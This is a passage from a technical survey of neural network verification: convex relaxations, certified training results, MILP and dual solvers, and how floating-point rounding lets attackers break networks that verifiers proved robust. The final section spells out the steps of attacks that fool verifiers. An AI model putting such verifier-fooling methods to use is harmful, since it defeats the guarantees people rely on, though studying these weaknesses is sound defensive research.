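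The full loss is uncertain because the MILP solver often reached its one-hour limit. The true robust error of this network lies between 16.25% and 34.37%, so LP-ALL misses between 27% and 45% of the images. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.05, the corresponding range is 4% to 45%, so wide that we learn little about the relaxation. The solver always finished on the networks trained with the dual bound, so the loss there is known exactly.

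In another row of their results, a PGD-trained network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons had a robust error of at most 30.81% by MILP, while the upper bound from LP-ALL was 60.14%. Interval arithmetic gives exact neuron bounds in the first layer, so this network has no loose bounds to compound with depth. The triangle relaxation alone therefore prevented a proof for at least 29% of the test images.

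Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. On MNIST, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance of PGD's nearest counterexample, both for ordinary and for PGD-trained networks. On CIFAR-10 the factor was between 1.5 and 2. The digit classifiers with layers of 100 neurons allow a comparison by depth:

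| Training | Hidden layers | Mean radius, LP-ALL | Mean distance, PGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 1.8 |
| ordinary | 9 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 2.2 |
| on PGD counterexamples | 2 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 1.9 |
| on PGD counterexamples | 9 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 3.7 |
| on the dual bound | 2 | 0.085 | 0.118 | 1.4 |
| on the dual bound | 9 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 1.4 |

The ratio doubles with depth in the PGD-trained networks, as expected if loose bounds compound, but does not change in those trained on the dual bound. Ten images are a small sample, and part of each ratio may be due to PGD missing closer counterexamples.

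### Training can shrink the gap

How a network was trained thus matters more than how precisely a verifier solves the LP. Wong and Kolter's training maximises the relaxed margin, which equals the true margin minus the gap. Gradient descent can raise the relaxed margin by making the network more robust or by making the gap smaller. An unstable neuron with a negative coefficient widens the gap by an amount that grows with the coefficient's size and with the largest error of the neuron's triangle. Training can therefore reduce the gap by shrinking the coefficient or by moving l or u to 0, which makes the neuron stable. This fits the counts by Tjeng and colleagues, who found 121 unstable ReLUs per image after Wong and Kolter's training and 546 after PGD training.

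Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues trained networks directly to have more stable ReLUs so that a MILP solver would finish sooner. Stable ReLUs need no triangle, so this training should also tighten the relaxation. Salman and colleagues note that it made the networks perform worse.

A small gap is of little use if the network is inaccurate. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL came within a third of a percentage point of the exact robust error, but the network misclassified 39% of the images without any attack.

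### Looser bounds often train better

In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained networks on plain interval bounds and, after careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy of the time, even though training on a tighter relaxation would be expected to work better. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues investigated this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) by training the same small convolutional digit classifier with five relaxations. They certified each network, for ε = 0.3, with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness by applying it to the same ordinary network and computing the area under the curve of certified images against ε.

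| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox: intervals for unstable neurons, exact equations otherwise | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals for the neuron bounds, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result on five of the six combinations of dataset and network, and were less than a percentage point behind the best on the sixth.

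Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with the best weights for each, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies at least as large a share of inputs as a looser one. This is because, on the looser relaxation's best weights, the tighter one certifies every input that the looser one does, and possibly more. Since hBox is strictly tighter than intervals and still did worse, gradient descent must have found worse weights; the relaxation itself cannot be the cause.

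They propose two reasons. One is that some bounds jump when the weights change. Consider a neuron with pre-activation z = x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a constant that training adjusts, and let the output be max(0, z) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1. CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0 when |l| is at least u, that is, when w ≤ 0, which gives the exact bound of 1. When w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to slope 1 and the bound becomes w, so it jumps from 1 to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is 1 for all w in this range.

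The other reason is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Fast-Lin's bound in this example is (1 + w²)/2, which is continuous but curved. In deeper networks, the slopes u/(u − l) of one layer enter the bounds of the next, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows rapidly with depth. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a degree of up to 60,000 in the size of a step in the first-layer weights. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. Interval bounds remain piecewise linear in the size of this step at any depth.

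The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish these causes. An experiment with artificially widened intervals gives better evidence. Widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU gave a certified share of 80.0%. Other versions widened the intervals by less, so they were strictly tighter, but their bounds jumped. These gave 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with many. Jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but they do not always. Attempts to remove the jumps or the sensitivity from existing relaxations usually made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations worked better for training than intervals.

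In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. This made training with tighter relaxations work, which supports the view that the obstacle to such training lies in the optimisation.

### Certified training in 2026 and its price

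The leading methods for ReLU networks still use interval bounds, but only in part. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at a counterexample that PGD finds and the loss computed from interval bounds. MTL-IBP, one of these methods, trains on a mixture:

(1 − α)·(loss at PGD's point) + α·(loss from interval bounds).

The mixture may be smaller than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The proof comes from a branch-and-bound verifier run after training.

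Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, which is a network with the same architecture trained only on PGD counterexamples. In CC-Dist, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced, the new network also learns to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces the PGD loss in the mixture: at PGD's point, the new network should give the same class probabilities as the teacher gives for the unaltered image. Melis and colleagues compare the methods on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes. Each entry gives the accuracy on unaltered images and then the certified accuracy, in per cent, with ε in grey levels out of 255:

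| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

Mixing in PGD helped a lot for small input changes, but for changes of 8 grey levels, the best ReLU method certifies only half a percentage point more than intervals alone. SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better there. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the input does.

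The price in ordinary accuracy is clearest from a comparison of AD-CERT's networks with their teachers on CIFAR-10:

| Network | ε | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained teacher | 2 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 2 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| PGD-trained teacher | 8 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| AD-CERT | 8 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

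Verification loses little accuracy on AD-CERT's networks, whose certified accuracy is 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points below their accuracy under attack. The larger loss is now in the networks themselves, which are 9 to 20 points less accurate on unaltered images than their teachers.

The figure of "about 0%" comes from ten images per teacher, none of which α,β-CROWN could verify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested his own teachers on 500 images and certified 1.2% of the images at 2 grey levels and none at 8. On TinyImageNet, however, he certified 17.4% for the teacher, so PGD training does not always rule out certification. He certified 32.6% for the network trained with CC-Dist.

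The weight α on the interval loss controls the trade-off. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. A small share of interval loss is enough to keep a network verifiable, and a larger share reduces all three accuracies.

### What a relaxation can handle exactly

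De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8 grey levels. A related theoretical question is whether there are functions for which a relaxation loses accuracy on every network that computes them. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call a relaxation precise for a network if, on every input box, its lower and upper bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the output. They ask which functions can be computed by at least one finite ReLU network for which the relaxation is precise.

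Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

Exactness is another matter. The function |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and on the box from −1 to 1 interval arithmetic bounds this sum by 2 instead of 1. Rewriting the network does not help. Matthew Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computes |x| with precise interval bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give two further theorems:

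- For every neural network that classifies three points, some valid specification over these points exists that interval analysis cannot prove.
- For every radius α < 1, there is a set of O(1/α) points, separated by distance 2 and with robust radius α, for which interval analysis cannot prove that any network with one hidden layer classifies them robustly.

The first theorem is compatible with the approximation result because the approximation result allows the network to be built to meet a tolerance chosen in advance. The first theorem concerns a network that is already fixed, for which one can find a true property that interval bounds are too imprecise to prove.

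Tighter relaxations can handle more. For continuous piecewise-linear functions of one input on a bounded interval, Baader and colleagues prove the following:

| Relaxation | Functions that some finite ReLU network computes with precise bounds |
|---|---|
| Intervals | all monotone ones, but not all convex ones |
| One upper line and a lower line of fixed slope, 0 or 1 | all monotone and all convex ones |
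| Triangles | all monotone and all convex ones |
| All neurons of a layer enclosed jointly | all of them, with one hidden layer |

For |x|, the triangles give a sum of at most (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is the exact maximum. Triangles also allow more choice in how the network is built. A convex function with k bends can be written as a linear function plus one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. Triangles give precise bounds for all 2^k of these networks, while a lower line of slope 0 gives them for only one, which has no separate linear term. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks if the optimisation problems were solved.

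With two inputs, this advantage ends. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x1, x2) in such a way that the triangle relaxation is precise. It follows that no single-neuron relaxation can handle all convex, monotone, piecewise-linear functions of two inputs. The proof zooms in on a point where x1 = x2. Close enough to a suitable point of this kind, every ReLU in the network is always on, always off, or switches exactly on the line x1 = x2. There, the whole network can be replaced by one of the form

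b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + α·max(0, x1 − x2)

without loosening its relaxation. To equal the maximum, this must be x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), and its triangle allows 1.5 on the unit square where the true maximum is 1.

The failure is striking because the exact bounds are easy to find. A function that increases in both inputs takes its smallest and largest values at two opposite corners of the box, so running the network twice is enough. But the theorem doesn't rule out accurate, certifiable classifiers, because it concerns exact bounds on every box, and a robustness proof needs only a positive bound on one. The approximation result for intervals suggests that such classifiers are possible.

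Enclosing several neurons together removes part of the limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even the best joint enclosure of every layer leaves a gap for some ReLU networks, but that rewriting any such network can remove the gap without changing the network's function. No single-neuron relaxation can achieve this.

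## Tighter relaxations and what they cost

A triangle depends only on the interval from l to u, so it leaves out which inputs produced a given pre-activation. In the small network, z1 is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the triangle allows a1 = 1 at either point. It also leaves out what the other neurons do at the same input. Restoring either kind of information is enough to prove the small network's property without splitting a neuron.

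### Enclosing a neuron over its inputs

Anderson and colleagues enclosed the whole neuron, a = max(0, w·x + b), over the box that contains its inputs. The output is a convex function of the inputs, so the smallest concave function above it depends only on the values at the corners of the box. The first neuron of the small network outputs 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, which gives

a1 ≤ 1 + x1 and a1 ≤ 1 + x2.

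The upper line of the triangle, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of these two bounds, so the smaller of them is never above it. The second neuron outputs 2 only at (1, −1), which gives

a2 ≤ 1 + x1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so y ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

The same inequalities work for the maximum of two numbers, which Baader and colleagues proved no ReLU network can compute with precise triangle bounds. In x2 + max(0, x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the inequalities limit the neuron's output a to a ≤ x1 and a ≤ 1 − x2. The network's output is then at most 1, whereas the triangle relaxation gives a bound of 1.5.

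The difference can be arbitrarily large. A neuron that adds up n inputs between −1 and 1 outputs 0 at any corner of the input box where half of the inputs are 1 and half are −1. The triangle allows outputs up to n/2 there, while the new relaxation is exact at every corner.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, give the general formula. For each input i, let Li be the end of its range where wi·xi is smallest, and Ui the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at Li and all others are at Ui. Choose a set I and one more input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0, but adding h to the set makes it negative. Then

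a ≤ sum over i in I of wi·(xi − Li) + ℓ(I)·(xh − Lh)/(Uh − Lh).

We only need to check this inequality at the corners. The right-hand side is never negative, so only the pre-activation could exceed it. If h is at Uh, the right-hand side is ℓ(I) plus whatever the inputs in I add by moving away from their low ends, and the pre-activation is at most that sum. If h is at Lh, the last term is 0, so the right-hand side is just those additions, and the pre-activation is at most the same additions plus a negative number.

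Together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the box, these inequalities describe the convex hull exactly. There can be up to 1,260 of them for a neuron with 10 inputs and about 5·10^30 for one with 100, so a solver adds them only as needed. To find the tightest inequality at a given point, it computes how far each input has moved from Li towards Ui, as a fraction. It then adds inputs to I in increasing order of that fraction, stopping just before ℓ(I) would become negative. The next input is h. Apart from the sorting, which a more careful algorithm avoids, this takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

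With the triangle relaxation, the LP returned the false counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5. For both neurons, the fraction is 1 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, so the rule gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these two inequalities to the LP and solving it again gives the exact answer.

In deeper layers the box itself is an approximation, because it lets the inputs vary independently. For the earlier neuron with pre-activation a1 + a2 − 2, with a1 and a2 between 0 and 2, the formula gives only a3 ≤ a1 and a3 ≤ a2. These constraints allow an output of 1 at a1 = a2 = 1, although the neuron is never on. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, warn that the new relaxation can be looser than the triangle if it leaves out the bounds l and u, so a verifier should keep both sets of constraints.

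### The gain in proofs and in time

A MILP solver can use the same inequalities, written with the 0/1 variable s. Anderson and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, with 100 robustness questions for boxes of radius 0.1 and a limit of 1,800 seconds each. They also tried an older formulation that is equally tight for a single neuron but gives every neuron its own copy of its inputs. The average times (geometric means, in seconds) were:

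| Formulation | Ordinary training | Training with a penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| big-M plus the new inequalities | 174 | 9 |
| big-M with Gurobi's own added inequalities | 1,233 | 435 |
| big-M alone | 1,800 | 1,646 |
| copies of the inputs | 890 | 1,120 |

The new inequalities made the solver 7 times faster on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. The copies also give a tight relaxation, but their additional variables slow down every LP, so tightness alone isn't enough to make the solver fast.

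Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the inequalities without splitting. Their method OptC2V solves the LP with triangles, adds each neuron's most violated inequality, and repeats this three times. FastC2V uses backward substitution. It finds the input where the current bound is lowest, passes that input forward through the bounding lines, and replaces a neuron's upper line wherever one of the new inequalities is violated.

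On the small network, the first bound is 0.5 − x1, which has its minimum of −0.5 along the edge x1 = 1. If FastC2V picks the point (1, −1) on that edge, it replaces the first neuron's line with 1 + x2, but the bound on y stays at −0.5, now reached at (1, 1). A second update replaces the other neuron's line with 1 − x2, and the bound rises to 0.5. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues made only one update in their experiments.

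The table gives how many of the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images were proved robust, and the average time per image. The first three networks classify digits, and the third had certified training.

| Method | 6 × 100 neurons | 9 × 200 neurons | Large convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
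| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| LP with triangles | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| No counterexample found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the LP with triangles on six of the seven networks tested, and it was faster on all seven. OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as that LP. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 2.7, but its table shows 4.1 for the large convolutional network.) On the 6 × 100 network, OptC2V still verified only about half of the images for which nobody had found a counterexample.

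Almost an hour per image is too slow for most purposes, so De Palma and colleagues solved the dual problem on a GPU. Each inequality has its own multiplier, and there are far too many multipliers to store. Their solver Active Set starts with the multipliers of the ordinary big-M constraints, improves them by gradient ascent, and periodically adds multipliers for the most violated inequalities. The others stay at 0, and the bound is valid at every step. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Active Set took about a twentieth of the time Gurobi needed with one added inequality per neuron, and its bounds were tighter on average. A second solver, Saddle Point, stores only certain sums of the multipliers, so its memory use does not grow with the number of inequalities. However, it needs more steps to reach good bounds.

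### Enclosing several neurons together

Each inequality so far describes a single neuron. The verifier kPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the convex hull for up to k unstable neurons in a layer together.

In the small network, the pairs (z1, z2) that can occur form a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The sum a1 + a2 is 2 at the first two corners and 0 at the others. Because the sum is convex, a linear function that is at least as large at the corners bounds it everywhere:

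a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 1.

This again gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and y ≥ 0.5. But the joint constraint is stronger than this result suggests. For a property of y + x1, it gives the true minimum of 1.5. The triangles and the inequalities over the input box both give 0.5, because at (0, 0) they allow a1 = a2 = 1.

Relaxing neurons in groups takes more computation as the number of groups grows. A layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and computing a convex hull becomes harder with every neuron added to the group. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues cite reported average times for kPoly of 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image. kPoly verified more images than OptC2V on the 6 × 100 network (441 against 429), but OptC2V verified more on five of the seven networks. The two methods use different information, so a verifier could combine them. PRIMA, a later verifier by Mark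 Niklas Müller and colleagues, approximates the convex hulls to save time.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* points out that grouping only unstable neurons is sometimes no tighter than the triangle relaxation. For example, the network x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) has a single unstable neuron, so there is no group to form. Including stable neurons, or all of the layer's inputs, in the enclosure fixes this.

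### Choosing a few neurons

Ido Shmuel and Guy Katz propose a compromise in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*. Their method first runs DeepPoly. If that fails, it picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from rules for choosing which neuron to split. It then bounds sums and differences of these neurons' relaxation errors, with 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three. For each combination, it computes a bound for each on/off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeps the loosest, which is valid for all patterns. Finally, it solves LPs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

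They added this to Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to run before the first split. For comparison, they wrote a version that forms groups throughout the network. The table shows how many robustness questions about digit classifiers each version settled within 14,100 seconds. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to 0.

| Network | Questions | DeepPoly only | A few neurons jointly | Groups everywhere |
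|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total, piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |

On the piecewise-linear networks, using a few joint constraints settled 41% more questions than DeepPoly alone and about six times as many as using groups everywhere. (The paper's text gives 156 for DeepPoly, but the rows of its table add up to 174.) Most of the gain comes from one network, the 8 × 100. In the last row, using groups everywhere did better than using a few joint constraints, settling every question in an average of 6,485 seconds. The comparison does not include kPoly or PRIMA themselves, and all the networks are small, with fewer than 1,000 hidden neurons.

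### What joint enclosures cannot do

With one hidden layer, enclosing all neurons jointly is always exact, because the output is a linear function of that layer. Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev show in the paper on multi-neuron relaxations that a second hidden layer can break this. In their example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u1 = max(0, −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

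u2 = max(0, −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. When both neurons are on, u1 + u2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When either is off, its term alone is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

But (u1, u2) takes the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) at the corners (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) of the input square. Any convex set that contains both values also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. Constraints on the later layers cannot exclude this point, because each links only neighbouring layers. So no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a minimum above 0, however many neurons it groups.

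Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. The result also holds for relaxations that enclose any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and for sigmoid and tanh networks. Rewriting the network removes the error and adds only a polynomial number of ReLUs. Dividing the input region into convex pieces also gives an exact answer, and joint enclosures need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

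### Semidefinite relaxation

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang proposed a relaxation in 2018 that links all neurons without choosing groups. Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a·(a − z) = 0.

The third constraint contains products of variables, so an LP cannot express it. A semidefinite program can express a relaxed version, in which every variable becomes a vector and every product becomes a dot product. The constant 1 becomes a vector of length 1, and x1 and x2 become vectors of length at most 1.

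For the small network, the third condition for both neurons gives

a1² + a2² = x1·(a1 + a2) + x2·(a1 − a2).

Let p be the length of a1 + a2 and q the length of a1 − a2. The left-hand side equals (p² + q²)/2, and the right-hand side is at most p + q. The largest p that satisfies (p² + q²)/2 ≤ p + q is 1 + √2, or about 2.414, at q = 1. So y is at least 0.086, which proves the property. This bound is tighter than the triangles' −0.5 but looser than the exact minimum of 0.5. The semidefinite relaxation certifies boxes of radius up to 1.035, compared with 0.833 for the triangles.

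Semidefinite relaxations are hard to scale because they have one unknown for every pair of variables. There are about 486,000 unknowns for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and there would be about 500 billion for a network with a million neurons. De Palma and colleagues note that specialised dual solvers have made semidefinite relaxations much faster to solve, as they have with LPs.

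### Cutting planes inside branch and bound

A cutting plane is a linear inequality that excludes part of a relaxation but none of the network's real behaviour. The inequalities over a neuron's input box are one family of cutting planes. GCP-CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, accepts any linear inequality, including ones that connect distant layers or contain the 0/1 variables s. It gives each inequality a multiplier and tunes the multipliers by gradient ascent, as β-CROWN does for splits, so it keeps the speed of backward substitution. A MILP solver supplies the inequalities.

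A successor, described in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives them from cases that the search has already closed. Suppose that the search on the small network has ruled out a counterexample with the first neuron on and the second off. In terms of the 0/1 variables, every counterexample must then satisfy

s1 − s2 ≤ 0.

This inequality and its mirror image, s2 − s1 ≤ 0, do not improve the LP, which still allows a1 + a2 = 3 with s1 = s2. Planet's shorter clause for this case, that the second neuron is on, is stronger because it sets s2 to 1. By symmetry, s1 is also 1. Then a1 + a2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which completes the proof.

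Both sources of inequalities have limitations. Shmuel and Katz point out that solving MILPs may not scale to larger networks, and that a verifier cannot learn from closed cases until it has started splitting.

### When tighter bounds pay

De Palma and colleagues compared looser and tighter bounds inside the same branch-and-bound search. They used 100 true robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a limit of one hour. "Loose" means a fast dual solver for the triangle relaxation. The other GPU versions switch from it to Active Set when a case looks hard. Each entry gives the average time, the average number of cases and the share of timeouts:

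| Bounds | Base, 3,172 ReLUs | Wide, 6,244 ReLUs | Deep, 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 827 s, 68,582, 19% | 534 s, 35,877, 12% | 253 s, 9,347, 4% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s, 10,449, 7% | 163 s, 2,402, 3% | 200 s, 2,710, 2% |
| Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s, 4,806, 6% | 181 s, 1,404, 3% | 148 s, 1,062, 1% |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 s, 7,485, 6% | 286 s, 1,635, 3% | 251 s, 1,119, 1% |
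| Gurobi, triangles plus one inequality per neuron | 949 s, 1,572, 15% | 762 s, 514, 6% | 800 s, 392, 2% |

A modest tightening helped on all three networks. On the base network, 100 steps of Active Set halved the time and reduced the number of cases by a factor of 6.6. Using 600 steps helped on two networks but not on the wide one, where it saved too few cases to make up for the extra time spent computing bounds. At 1,650 steps, the search was slower on every network. With Gurobi, the search examined the fewest cases but took longer on average than with the loose bounds, although it timed out less often. A general MILP solver with the same inequalities did far worse, timing out on 64% to 91% of the properties.

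The rule for switching explains this pattern. Each level of splitting doubles the number of cases. Suppose that a split raises the lower bound by 0.2 on average and the tighter relaxation raises it by 0.6. The tighter relaxation then saves about three levels, which reduces the number of cases by a factor of 8, so it is worth using if it takes less than 8 times as long per case. If a split already raises the bound by 0.6, the tighter relaxation saves only one level and must take less than twice as long. Tighter relaxations are therefore most useful where splitting a single neuron raises the bound only slightly.

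Loose bounds are faster on easy questions, because a few splits are enough to settle them. In Shmuel and Katz's tests, dozens of easy questions took longer with the joint constraints than without. A verifier that never splits can't make up for loose bounds this way, so every proof that FastC2V or OptC2V adds is one it would otherwise miss.

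## Rounding errors and other reasons to check the verdict

All the bounds so far assume exact real arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in double precision), so they round after every operation. Rounding errors in the verifier's calculations may make its proof wrong. The deployed network also rounds, so it may violate the property even if the proof is correct for the network in exact arithmetic.

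Most rounding errors are tiny, but an unlucky order of operations can make them large. Near 10^17, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16 apart. A computer that evaluates 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 from left to right therefore loses the 1 and returns 0, whereas 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 gives 1.

### How a false property can look proved

Take one neuron, a = max(0, x + 1), with x between 0 and 1, and the property 1.5 − a > 0. The property is false, since a is 2 at x = 1. A MILP with a single big-M constant describes the neuron by

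a ≥ 0, a ≥ x + 1, a ≤ M·s, a ≤ x + 1 + M·(1 − s).

Solvers collect the constants on one side, so the last constraint becomes a − x + M·s ≤ M + 1. With M = 10^17, the computer stores M + 1 as M. If s = 1, the constraint now requires a ≤ x. If s = 0, the third constraint requires a ≤ 0. Both contradict a ≥ x + 1, so the solver reports that no counterexample exists. In single precision, with about seven digits, M = 10^8 is enough to cause this.

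Sensible constants are much smaller, but solver tolerances can also cause errors. An LP solver typically stops when moving any one variable would lower the objective by no more than about 10^-6 per unit. If a variable can move by 10^6 units, the true minimum may be 1 lower than the reported one, so a reported minimum of 0.3 may be −0.7. Tight bounds l and u therefore make a proof more reliable as well as faster.

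Tolerances can also cause the opposite error. If the solver accepts s = 10^-5 as 0, then with M = 10^6 the constraint a ≤ M·s allows a neuron that should be off to output 10. This produces a false counterexample, which is less dangerous because running the network on that input exposes the error.

Ehlers's tool Planet calculated in double precision. When its search compared the values of two nodes, it required a difference of at least 0.0001, and it had no other protection against rounding. Ehlers considered this sufficient because the weights of his trained networks were not extreme. He also found no disagreement between Planet's verdicts and those of Yices, which computes with exact numbers. This is good evidence that the protection was sufficient for his test problems, but nobody had designed those networks to cause rounding errors.

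### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that break a verified network. Their main target was MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained a digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier to be robust, and chose 32 images for each that MIPVerify had proved robust. The attack has three steps:

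1. Darken the image until it is only just robust. A binary search looks for two brightness levels less than 10^-7 apart, such that MIPVerify proves robustness at the brighter level but not at the darker one.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the box around the brighter version where the correct class has almost the smallest possible margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 2·10^-7 to small patches of pixels, without leaving the box, and keep those that lower the margin when the real network runs.

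The third step works because changes this small make the computed output fluctuate erratically, even when no neuron switches on or off. The fluctuations depend on the software, so Jia and Rinard attacked five ways of computing the convolutional layers separately. The table shows how many of the 32 images they broke:

| Convolution method | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
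| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, they found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, was the easiest to attack. Many attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before the search got close enough to the boundary.

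The incomplete verifier CROWN resisted this attack because its relaxation gap acts as a safety margin. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard made it fail by designing the network as well. They set a neuron's bias so that the neuron was only just off throughout the box, and made the classification depend on whether it stayed off. CROWN merged the preceding layers into one, which changed the rounding, and verified the network as robust even though all five implementations had counterexamples.

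Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which rounding changes much more than a borderline case. Their network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its class depends on a neuron that computes

max(0, ω·b − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight and b is 1 for x up to 0.5 and smaller above that. The neuron should output 1 up to x = 0.5 and 0 almost immediately afterwards. The deployed network adds the bias of 1 last and gets this right. A solver that adds it earlier loses it, and the neuron then appears to be off for every input.

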